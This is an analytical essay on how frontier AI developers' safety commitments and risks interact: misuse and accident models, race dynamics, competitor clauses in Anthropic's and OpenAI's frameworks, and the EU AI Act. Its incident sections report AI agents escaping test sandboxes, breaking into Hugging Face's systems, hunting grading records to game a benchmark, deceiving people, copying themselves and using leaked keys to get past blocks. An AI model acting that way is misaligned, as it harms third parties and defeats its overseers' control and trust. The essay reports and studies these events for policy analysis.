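| Best shot | The largest effort | Harm that one good defence prevents, such as attacks on a flaw that someone has already repaired |

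When Anthropic's model found flaws in Firefox and Mozilla fixed them, every user who installed the update was safer, even though other AI companies had not looked for the flaws. Safety research can work the same way. If one developer finds a reliable way to keep agents within their instructions and publishes it, the others only have to adopt it.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found that people left the work to others least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. That is encouraging for preventing misuse, since no developer can count on a rival to make up for its own weak safeguards. But it helps only if everyone cares about the result. Varian shows that when people differ in how much they gain from protection relative to its cost, the one who gains least sets the level under the weakest-link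 rule, and nobody else benefits from doing more.

### Misuse and the attacker's choice

Someone who wants attack code needs a model that can write it, but not necessarily the best one available. Among capable models, they will probably prefer the one with the fewest obstacles. The least careful developer therefore sets the level of risk only among developers whose models are good enough for a particular attack.

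Suppose that in January four leading companies build models that can write a certain kind of exploit, and that their safeguards block 99 of every 100 attempts to misuse them. In July a follower publishes the weights of an equally capable model with no effective safeguards. Attackers can now avoid the leaders' safeguards completely by using that model. If the leaders had blocked 999 of every 1,000 attempts, a tenth as many would have succeeded in the first six months, but the extra protection would have made no difference after July. The leaders' safeguards limit this misuse only for roughly the length of the capability lag, which is three to seven months by most estimates.

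By July, however, the leaders will probably have stronger models, and only they can protect those models and control access to them. The follower decides how easily attackers can use the abilities of six months ago. The leaders' care matters a great deal if the worst attacks require the newest abilities, but less if an older model is enough, as it may be against a hospital with unpatched software.

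This problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. Varian finds that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join, because any newcomer might make the least effort. If nine of ten capable developers adopt a misuse policy, it may achieve little more than if eight do.

Attackers do not always choose the least protected model. OhmyNews' *먹지도 자지도 않는 해커, 혼자 취약점 찾아 공격하는 AI*, which covers a Google threat report of November 2026, describes criminals who broke into companies' cloud accounts and used the companies' language models at the victims' expense. In one case the bill exceeded $100,000 a day. Criminals also resold stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Google found that people had used its own Gemini service to build a platform for influencing opinion in Europe and the Middle East.

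Attackers who cared only about avoiding safeguards would probably not have used Gemini for this. Quality and convenience evidently matter too, so leading developers' safeguards can stop some misuse even after a less protected model appears. They are less likely to stop a determined attacker who has the hardware to run an open model. Google also reported that hackers were using open-source attack tools, but these tools can direct closed models as well as open ones, so their popularity does not show which models hackers prefer.

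### How the risks of accidents add up

Accident risks from different developers add up, and each developer can reduce only its own share. One developer's care does nothing to prevent another's accident, whereas one builder's extra work on Varian's wall can make up for another's laziness.

Let pᵢ be the probability that developer i causes a serious accident in a given year. If the developers' failures are independent, the probability of at least one accident is

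1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Here 1 − pᵢ is the probability that developer i gets through the year safely. The product of these probabilities across all developers, written with ∏, is the probability that all of them get through safely. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one does not.

The figures in this table are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Case | Risk from each of four leaders | Risk from one follower | Chance of at least one accident |
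|---|---|---|---|
| Careful leaders, careless follower | 0.5% | 3% | 4.9% |
| The leaders become more careful | 0.1% | 3% | 3.4% |
| The follower becomes as careful as the leaders | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Leaders with riskier systems, low-risk follower | 3% | 0.5% | 11.9% |
| The follower becomes perfectly safe | 3% | 0% | 11.5% |
| The leaders reduce their risk instead | 1% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The top three rows support the claim about careless developers. When the four leaders cut their own risk by four-fifths, the total falls only from 4.9% to 3.4%, and it cannot fall below 3% unless the follower improves. Even in these rows, though, the leaders' extra care removes almost a third of the total risk, so it is an exaggeration to say that the follower determines the total.

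In the bottom three rows, the leaders instead carry the higher risk, at 3% each, because their systems are more powerful, even if they take more care than the follower. Making the follower perfectly safe would reduce the total risk by only 0.4 percentage points, while cutting each leader's risk to 1% would reduce it by 7.5 points.

A developer's share of the risk depends on how capable its systems are, how many it runs and what they have access to, as well as on how careful it is. A cautious company running thousands of powerful agents could easily be more dangerous than a careless one running a few weak ones.

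An open-weight developer's share of the risk should include the risk from everyone who runs its model. If a thousand businesses each had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious accident with the model, together they would add a risk of about 1%. This is twice the follower's risk in the reversed example, and it comes from people the developer may not know about.

The formula is less reliable if accidents have a common cause. Developers train their models in similar ways and sometimes use the same software, so one flaw could cause failures at several companies in the same year. The chance of at least one accident in a year would then be lower than the formula predicts, but a year with one accident would be more likely to have several. The formula also counts all accidents equally, although an accident with a more capable system could do far more damage.

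### Accidents at the leading companies

Incidents in 2026 provide the best evidence of how much of this risk comes from the leading developers. The most serious known case is the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on hacking problems in July, with weaker safeguards than its public models have. The models got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

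Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. Many were looking for answers to test problems they could not solve. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Agents first reached the internet without permission in May. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been exploiting and restarted the tests, but the agents got out again within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, investigated independently, but Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they could not determine how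 well the company had handled the signs in May and June.

Other leading developers had similar failures. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which agents left test environments and reached real organisations' systems. It also cites a study by the UK's AISI in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Later that month, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number does not show how many were serious.

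The evidence about Google is weaker. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an October experiment by Trajectory Labs, an outside research company, with agents that it said ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers asked the agents for the official answers to maths problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. About 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the relevant maths benchmark, looking for administrators' passwords and grading records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real server and went back to it.

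Epoch could not confirm which model the agents used. The agents were trying to break in, which is less serious than succeeding, and an outside company had set them an impossible task. The case is some evidence of how Gemini behaves under pressure, but little evidence of how carefully Google runs its own tests.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all signed the Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks, and three of them received the Future of Life Institute's highest overall grades. The incidents are therefore strong evidence against using a company's promises to judge how much accident risk it creates. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside a private research environment, before the stage at which the United States offers voluntary review of new models. A framework that takes effect mainly when a company releases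 a model has the same weakness.

The known damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI said that its own customers' data was unaffected. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how often leading developers fail to contain their agents than of how likely a catastrophe is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the damage may not stay limited. He warns in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that similar events could easily occur in financial markets.

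### Did the followers have fewer incidents, or disclose fewer?

Reuters journalists examined more than 200 documents on Chinese AI agents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry. They found no evidence that any Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet, according to their report in The Straits Times, *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. They did find at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits of their instructions.

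One explanation is that the followers' systems are not yet good enough at hacking to break out. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research described the Chinese cases as the same warning signs that American companies see, but in less capable systems. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, said Chinese developers might have to make further advances before they encountered such incidents. This explanation fits the test results. Breaking into Hugging Face required exploiting several previously unknown flaws, and Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading models at building exploits. American companies also have most of the world's AI computing power, so they can run more agents, which creates more opportunities for something to go wrong.

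The other explanation is that incidents in China might not be publicly reported, as Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters. Chinese companies face less public scrutiny, and fewer of their employees speak out. However, DeepSeek did say in September that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards.

A case at Tencent gives some support to both explanations. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that Swarmchasers, a safety research group, found 2,818 attempts by agents on Tencent's cloud to extract information from Alibaba's map service. The agents were looking for details such as which entrances people commonly use at zoos and museums. After the service blocked them, they tried other routes, including access keys they found in public code. Most attempts failed.

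Tencent acknowledged the behaviour two days after Swarmchasers published its findings. It said its own models were not responsible and that it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models. This appears to be the first rogue-agent incident that a major Chinese company has admitted, and outsiders found it. But it was much milder than the attack on Hugging Face.

The leaders' disclosures are far from complete. Manifold Security, an AI security company, lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, companies took a median of 70 days to disclose these incidents and fully explained the cause in only 24% of cases. Slow and incomplete disclosure makes it harder for other developers to avoid the same failures,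 which reduces the best-shot benefit of one company's bad experience.

Serious attacks are harder to hide than minor ones because the victim can report them. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in three days before OpenAI's security team noticed the activity that led it to OpenAI's own agents. If a follower's agents had done similar damage to a foreign company, there is a good chance the victim would have said so. The lack of any known case suggests that followers really had fewer serious incidents in 2026. It is much weaker evidence about minor incidents, or about attacks on other Chinese companies. Alibaba declined to comment even after Swarmchasers published the evidence about its map service.

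The followers' share of the risk could grow quickly. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Kimi K3 has already escaped from a test environment, and The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) notes that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done the same. Chatham House cites AISI research in which every model tested sometimes cheated to achieve an objective, so there is little reason to expect followers' models to behave better. If followers run equally capable agents with less monitoring, each could pose more risk than the leaders did at the same stage, although by then the leaders will have stronger systems to contain.

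### A race in which only the winner's care counts

The accident formula assumes that every developer's failures matter. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines the opposite case, in which the first truly powerful AI is so transformative that only its builder's care matters.

In their model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner builds a safe system with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

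Each team gives its own success a value of 1 and a disaster a value of 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth slightly less than s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as

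s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and one that is 0.3 ahead has a 70% chance. The runner-up raises this risk without building anything, because the leader has to hurry to stay ahead.

A follower can thus matter even if its own systems never cause an accident. Its effect in this model depends on how close it is to the leader and whether it might cut corners. A runner-up that could convincingly promise not to cut corners would give the leader room to be careful, which is an argument for commitments that rivals can verify. Armstrong and colleagues do not include such promises in their model, and they assume all teams have the same motives.

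Adding competitors usually increases the danger. Capabilities in the model vary at random between 0 and μ, and a high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and both μ and e are 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Making everyone's capability public raises the two-team figure to 67%, because teams that know they are close have more reason to take risks.

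However, more competitors can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the formulas give a 2.1% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five.

The race model describes 2026 poorly, because several companies have reached similar levels of capability within months of one another and none has won outright. It would become more relevant if one company's AI began to improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up. A careless developer could then matter a great deal if it were close to the lead, but would hardly matter if it were far behind.

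### One optimistic release is enough

A developer can also release a dangerous open model without being careless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine N people who could each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the world. Each estimates the action's net benefit, with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive.

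If the action is harmful, let p be the chance that one person mistakenly thinks it is beneficial. The chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which has the same form as the accident formula. Suppose the true value of the action is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would then wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

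Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is subject to the unilateralist's curse, because one release is enough and nobody can reverse it. The company that publishes may be as competent as the others and just happen to have the most optimistic estimate of the risk. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a similar problem in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

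Asking each developer to do its honest best would not solve this problem. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people should allow for the possibility that they are the only ones in favour of going ahead. In one version of their model, each person should act only if they estimate the action's value at above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. People could also hold a vote or defer to an institution. A developer about to publish the most capable hacking model yet would first have to ask why companies with similar models had kept theirs private.

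Some assumptions behind the unilateralist's curse do not fit AI developers. The companies see the same benchmarks and government test results, so their errors are not independent. If they all made the same error, adding more companies would not increase the risk. On the other hand, a company may profit from releasing a model even when it suspects the world would be better off without it. The curse is strongest for the first release at each new level of danger, because a second model with the same abilities adds less harm.

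Critics say that acting alone has often been good for the world. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit the historical record does not clearly support their advice to conform. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably disagreed, but also Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 and started a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland. The objection is a good reason not to make everyone defer to the majority on every question. It is less persuasive when an action is irreversible, the possible harm is very large and waiting a few months would lose little of the benefit.

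If a joint pause works only when every capable developer takes part, one company that sincerely thinks the pause is a mistake can make it fail by refusing to join. The more companies an agreement needs, the more likely it is that one will refuse.

### When the claim about holdouts is true

For each risk, the table lists what must be true for the least careful developer to set the level of risk, and what would make that claim false.

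| Harm | The claim is true if | The claim is false if |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The developer's model is good enough for the attack, attackers can easily get it, and defenders cannot prepare before it appears | The attack needs abilities that only the leaders have, or attackers keep using the leaders' models |
| Separate accidents | The developer carries more risk than all the others combined | The leaders' more powerful systems and larger numbers of agents outweigh their extra care |
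| A race with one winner | The developer could win, or is close enough to make the leader hurry | The leader is far ahead, or the rivals hardly mind who wins |
| An irreversible open release | One developer's optimism makes a new level of danger public | Equally dangerous weights are already public, or developers decide together |

The conditions in the middle column roughly hold for cyberattacks that need only the AI capabilities of several months ago. Open models such as GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, outsiders have bypassed their safeguards, and many organisations are slow to patch their software. The evidence from 2026 suggests the opposite for accidents, because the worst known incident came from a leading company with a published framework.

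A claim about total risk also has to assume whether misuse or loss of control is the larger danger, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the balance between them. If most of the danger comes from misuse, getting the least careful capable developer to improve could reduce risk more than further care by the leaders. If loss of control is the larger danger, the leaders' own systems deserve more attention, at least until the followers catch up.

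## How rivals without commitments change the promises of the leaders

A developer without a safety framework can raise risk indirectly if a leading company weakens its own promises in response. Several leaders' frameworks now contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if rivals go ahead without them. Anthropic's is the best-documented case, because the company published its reasons for replacing an earlier promise to pause.

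### Anthropic's original promise

In its first safety policy, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to applying a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of ability. The policy defined ASL-3, which mainly concerns people with modest expertise making chemical or biological weapons, in some detail, but left the higher levels largely undefined. If a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, Anthropic would have to wait. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

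Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

People disagree about how binding Anthropic's earlier policy was. An advocate of the later change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. The policy therefore had an escape clause before 2026, but outsiders had some reason to think Anthropic would not use it.

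### The lead condition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) separated what the company would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

A promise to delay survives in an appendix, but only for "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

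- Anthropic is ahead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a similar model. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument for their own. It will then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

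Suppose Anthropic trains a highly capable model and cannot show that it is safe, while a rival is three months behind. Anthropic could hardly claim that no competitor will soon have a similar model, so the first promise would not apply. If the rival can't show that its own model is safe either, the second promise would not apply. Anthropic would then have no commitment to delay, even though the rival's existence would not make Anthropic's model any less dangerous. Neither promise would apply if Anthropic were unsure what its rivals were doing, because both require positive evidence.

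A holdout affects the second promise most, because that promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. A single capable company that publishes nothing could cancel it, even if that company takes good precautions in private.

After readers asked about the new wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) said that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment required it. This signals an intention, but outsiders can't hold the company to a promise to consider pausing.

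### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the total risk depends on several developers. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research on the latest models.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added three practical problems:

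- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
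- One company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels. A report by the research organisation RAND says that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

The last problem is the most serious, because a promise to pause until that kind of security exists could mean stopping indefinitely. Ambiguity is a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, because Anthropic had already dealt with it in May 2025 by applying ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof, at what it calls reasonable cost.

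### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, ten months before version 3.0. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Preparedness Framework v2* sets out who makes such decisions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic can show neither that it has a clear lead nor that all relevant competitors have contained the risk |
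| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| Disclosure | A public acknowledgement of the adjustment | A published account of how rivals' models and safeguards compare, how this affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and what Anthropic did to encourage regulation |
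| Remaining protection | Safeguards "at a level more protective", with no meaningful increase in overall risk | Safeguards that Anthropic plans to maintain whatever others do, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic promises to disclose more if it considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals. In that case, it also needs the approval of its Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

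OpenAI's condition is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI can relax its requirements only after a rival releases something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's first promise lapses as soon as a competitor gets close, even if that competitor is careful.

The promises OpenAI would keep are less reassuring than they sound. "More protective" presumably means more protective than the rival, and if the rival has published open weights, almost any working safeguard would qualify. The seemingly stricter promise not to increase overall risk would also be easy to keep, because once attackers have an unprotected model, weakening the safeguards on a second model of the same ability adds little misuse. A single release by a developer without commitments could therefore both trigger the clause and supply most of the justification for using it.

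In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal requirements and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so the clause presumably remains in effect.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's clause is less specific. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute has asked the company to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments" and found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

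Meta's original framework made its promises depend on rivals through its "uniquely enable" condition. METR records that Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. Under this condition, another company's release could cancel that duty without Meta deciding or announcing anything. Part of Meta's current definition of critical risk still depends on rivals in this way.

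### The charge of moving the goalposts

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said these retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios quoted them calling the changes "moving the goalposts". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

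Anthropic's collective-action argument is that if one company holds back, less careful ones will take the lead. The argument is fairly persuasive when the risk is misuse, because a long pause by one company would prevent little harm once a trailing competitor had released a model without safeguards.

The reply is weaker for loss of control. A company that stops training a dangerous system immediately removes its own share of the accident risk, and the worst known incident of 2026 happened at a leading company. To justify continuing, Anthropic has to show that its presence at the frontier reduces the danger from rivals' systems by more than its own systems add. This may be true, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it.

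The reply also assumes that a company would lose its lead if it paused. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to pause for a limited time, for instance by promising to wait two months whenever it could not show that a new model was safe. It would have lost some of its lead but would not have had to stop indefinitely. Version 3.0 contains no such promise.

### Did holdouts cause the retreat?

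In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue "has not yet arisen", and it left that sentence unchanged in July. It was preparing for a future problem, and no particular rival without commitments had forced it to give up a pause.

Anthropic's choice of which promises to weaken also suggests that holdouts were not the main cause. It promised to maintain or improve its filters against helping amateurs make biological weapons, whatever others did. It might have relaxed those filters if it had been reacting to unprotected open models, which make them easier to avoid. It made the delay conditional for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and the companies most likely to build those first are other leaders with large amounts of computing power.

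Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A condition of having a significant lead depends on the nearest rival, so by Amodei's account American competitors would usually be the first to prevent a company from meeting it. If open models are only three to seven months behind, as the shorter estimates suggest, Chinese followers would matter almost as much.

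Some evidence supports the other side. OpenAI announced its clause three months after DeepSeek released R1, and the release of a powerful open model fits the clause's trigger well. But the timing could be a coincidence, and the clause would apply equally to a careless American rival. xAI complicates the distinction further because it competes with the leaders and has a framework that hardly constrains it.

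The Wall Street Journal, as thezvi notes, attributed the change in Anthropic's commitments to competitive pressure, but this explanation does not separate rivals with no safety framework from rivals with a similar one. Some of the pressure came from neither group. Better tests or a more active American government would have removed two of Anthropic's practical problems, even if every rival without a framework had stayed the same.

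Several kinds of evidence could separate the two causes:

- If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model because of its rivals, its published comparison should show which rivals influenced the decision.
- Suppose DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral adopted strong frameworks. If the leaders then restored their promises to pause, holdouts were probably an important cause. If they restored them only after an agreement among American companies, competition among the leaders mattered more.
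- Internal records from before each change could show whether executives were discussing open-weight releases or the next models from their closest competitors.

On the evidence so far, competition among the leading developers looks like a larger cause of their weakened safety commitments than rivals that have made none. Those rivals make the weakening easier to defend, and they could become a direct cause if they catch up.

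### Calls to slow down together

By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that every such call depended on several well-funded companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to slow down or pause first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause or who would settle disputes.

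Under those terms, one capable holdout could prevent a pause without openly refusing to join, simply by not letting anyone verify its conduct.

Amodei tried to separate the steps that need partners from those that don't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarises the three-part plan from his September essay:

1. companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's;
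2. democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI;
3. the United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has begun working with such evaluators. The other two steps require governments and competitors to take part, and the third also requires China to cooperate with a country that is restricting its access to chips.

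In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, the part of the plan that a company can carry out without slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. That delay shows that a company can hold back a model without a joint agreement. But if Meta stayed out of a joint slowdown, the others would have a reason not to slow down either, so a leader with a published framework could block one just as a rival without a framework could.

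### A delay without partners

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed early training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

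Anthropic's delay of its next model is the best evidence against the claim that a leader cannot slow down alone. Anthropic has close competitors, and none had agreed to match the delay. Amodei said the setbacks had been costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, so the jump does not prove that investors reward caution, but they evidently did not punish this delay severely.

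The six-week delay is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the six to twelve months that Amodei gives for Chinese models. By his figures, Anthropic could wait several months before a Chinese developer overtook it, but an American rival might overtake it much sooner. An agreement among American companies could therefore create time for safety work even if no Chinese developer joined. Followers might also slow down somewhat, because they rely partly on methods and model outputs that the leaders produce first.

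Amodei does not want to use all of that time. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Chinese developers thus limit how long he thinks a slowdown should last, though they were probably not the main reason Anthropic changed its policy.

### When followers copy the leaders

Leaders' commitments can also influence their rivals. Anthropic says that its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later copied its filters against biological weapons. The order of events is consistent with this account. However, METR had proposed the idea of a framework, and governments were pressing companies for commitments at the Bletchley summit at around the same time, so Anthropic's example was probably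 one of several causes.

Amodei calls this process a "Race to the Top" and says hiring is one way it works. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because it helps them get the job. He also objects that Anthropic has to build leading models to have this influence, which encourages rivals to race on capability too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but says the approach still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

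Recruitment probably has less effect on the holdouts, because it depends on companies competing for the same people, and DeepSeek is unlikely to lose many candidates to a company in San Francisco. Followers still adopt some of the leaders' practices. Z.ai's delay before publishing GLM-5.3 resembled Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, though Z.ai set no condition for ending the delay.

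A follower writing its first framework can now also copy the leaders' weakened commitments, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses as precedents. If Z.ai or Mistral adopted the same kind of clause, each company could justify going ahead by citing the others' lack of restraint, and none of their published frameworks would contain a promise to stop.

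## Which laws and outside tests reach developers that promise little

A company whose safety promises depend on its rivals can excuse doing less by pointing to one that has promised less. A law weakens that excuse because it can bind the rivals too. Government testers can examine a model without any promise from its developer if they can download it. The largest gaps in both approaches concern foreign developers and weights that are already public.

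### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to more of the developers that promise little than any other law does. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market. A Chinese developer can therefore come under the Act without an office or a paying customer in Europe.

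The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The developer then has to:

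- notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will;
- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on.

This covers much of what a safety framework does, though the list does not name a test result at which a company must withhold a model.

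The threshold is low enough to cover some Chinese developers. In October 2026, the largest released Chinese model had used about twice that much computation. A developer above the threshold may still argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, as fast followers could to stay outside the Seoul commitments. But under the Act the Commission decides whether to accept that argument, whereas a Seoul signatory could decide for itself.

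### What the open-source exemption leaves in force

Under the EU AI Act, developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on their models, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk, so the most capable open models are subject to the same rules as closed ones.

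Some open-weight models would not qualify anyway, because the licence has to allow people to use, modify and distribute the model without monetisation. Mistral, for example, requires anyone who offers Mistral Large 4 as a service to get a separate licence.

The more serious gap is that, according to the Commission's guidelines, people who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so someone who uploads an unprotected version of a powerful model has no duty under these rules to assess its risks. The original developer does have that duty, and can fulfil it properly only by considering before release how people will modify the weights.

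### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

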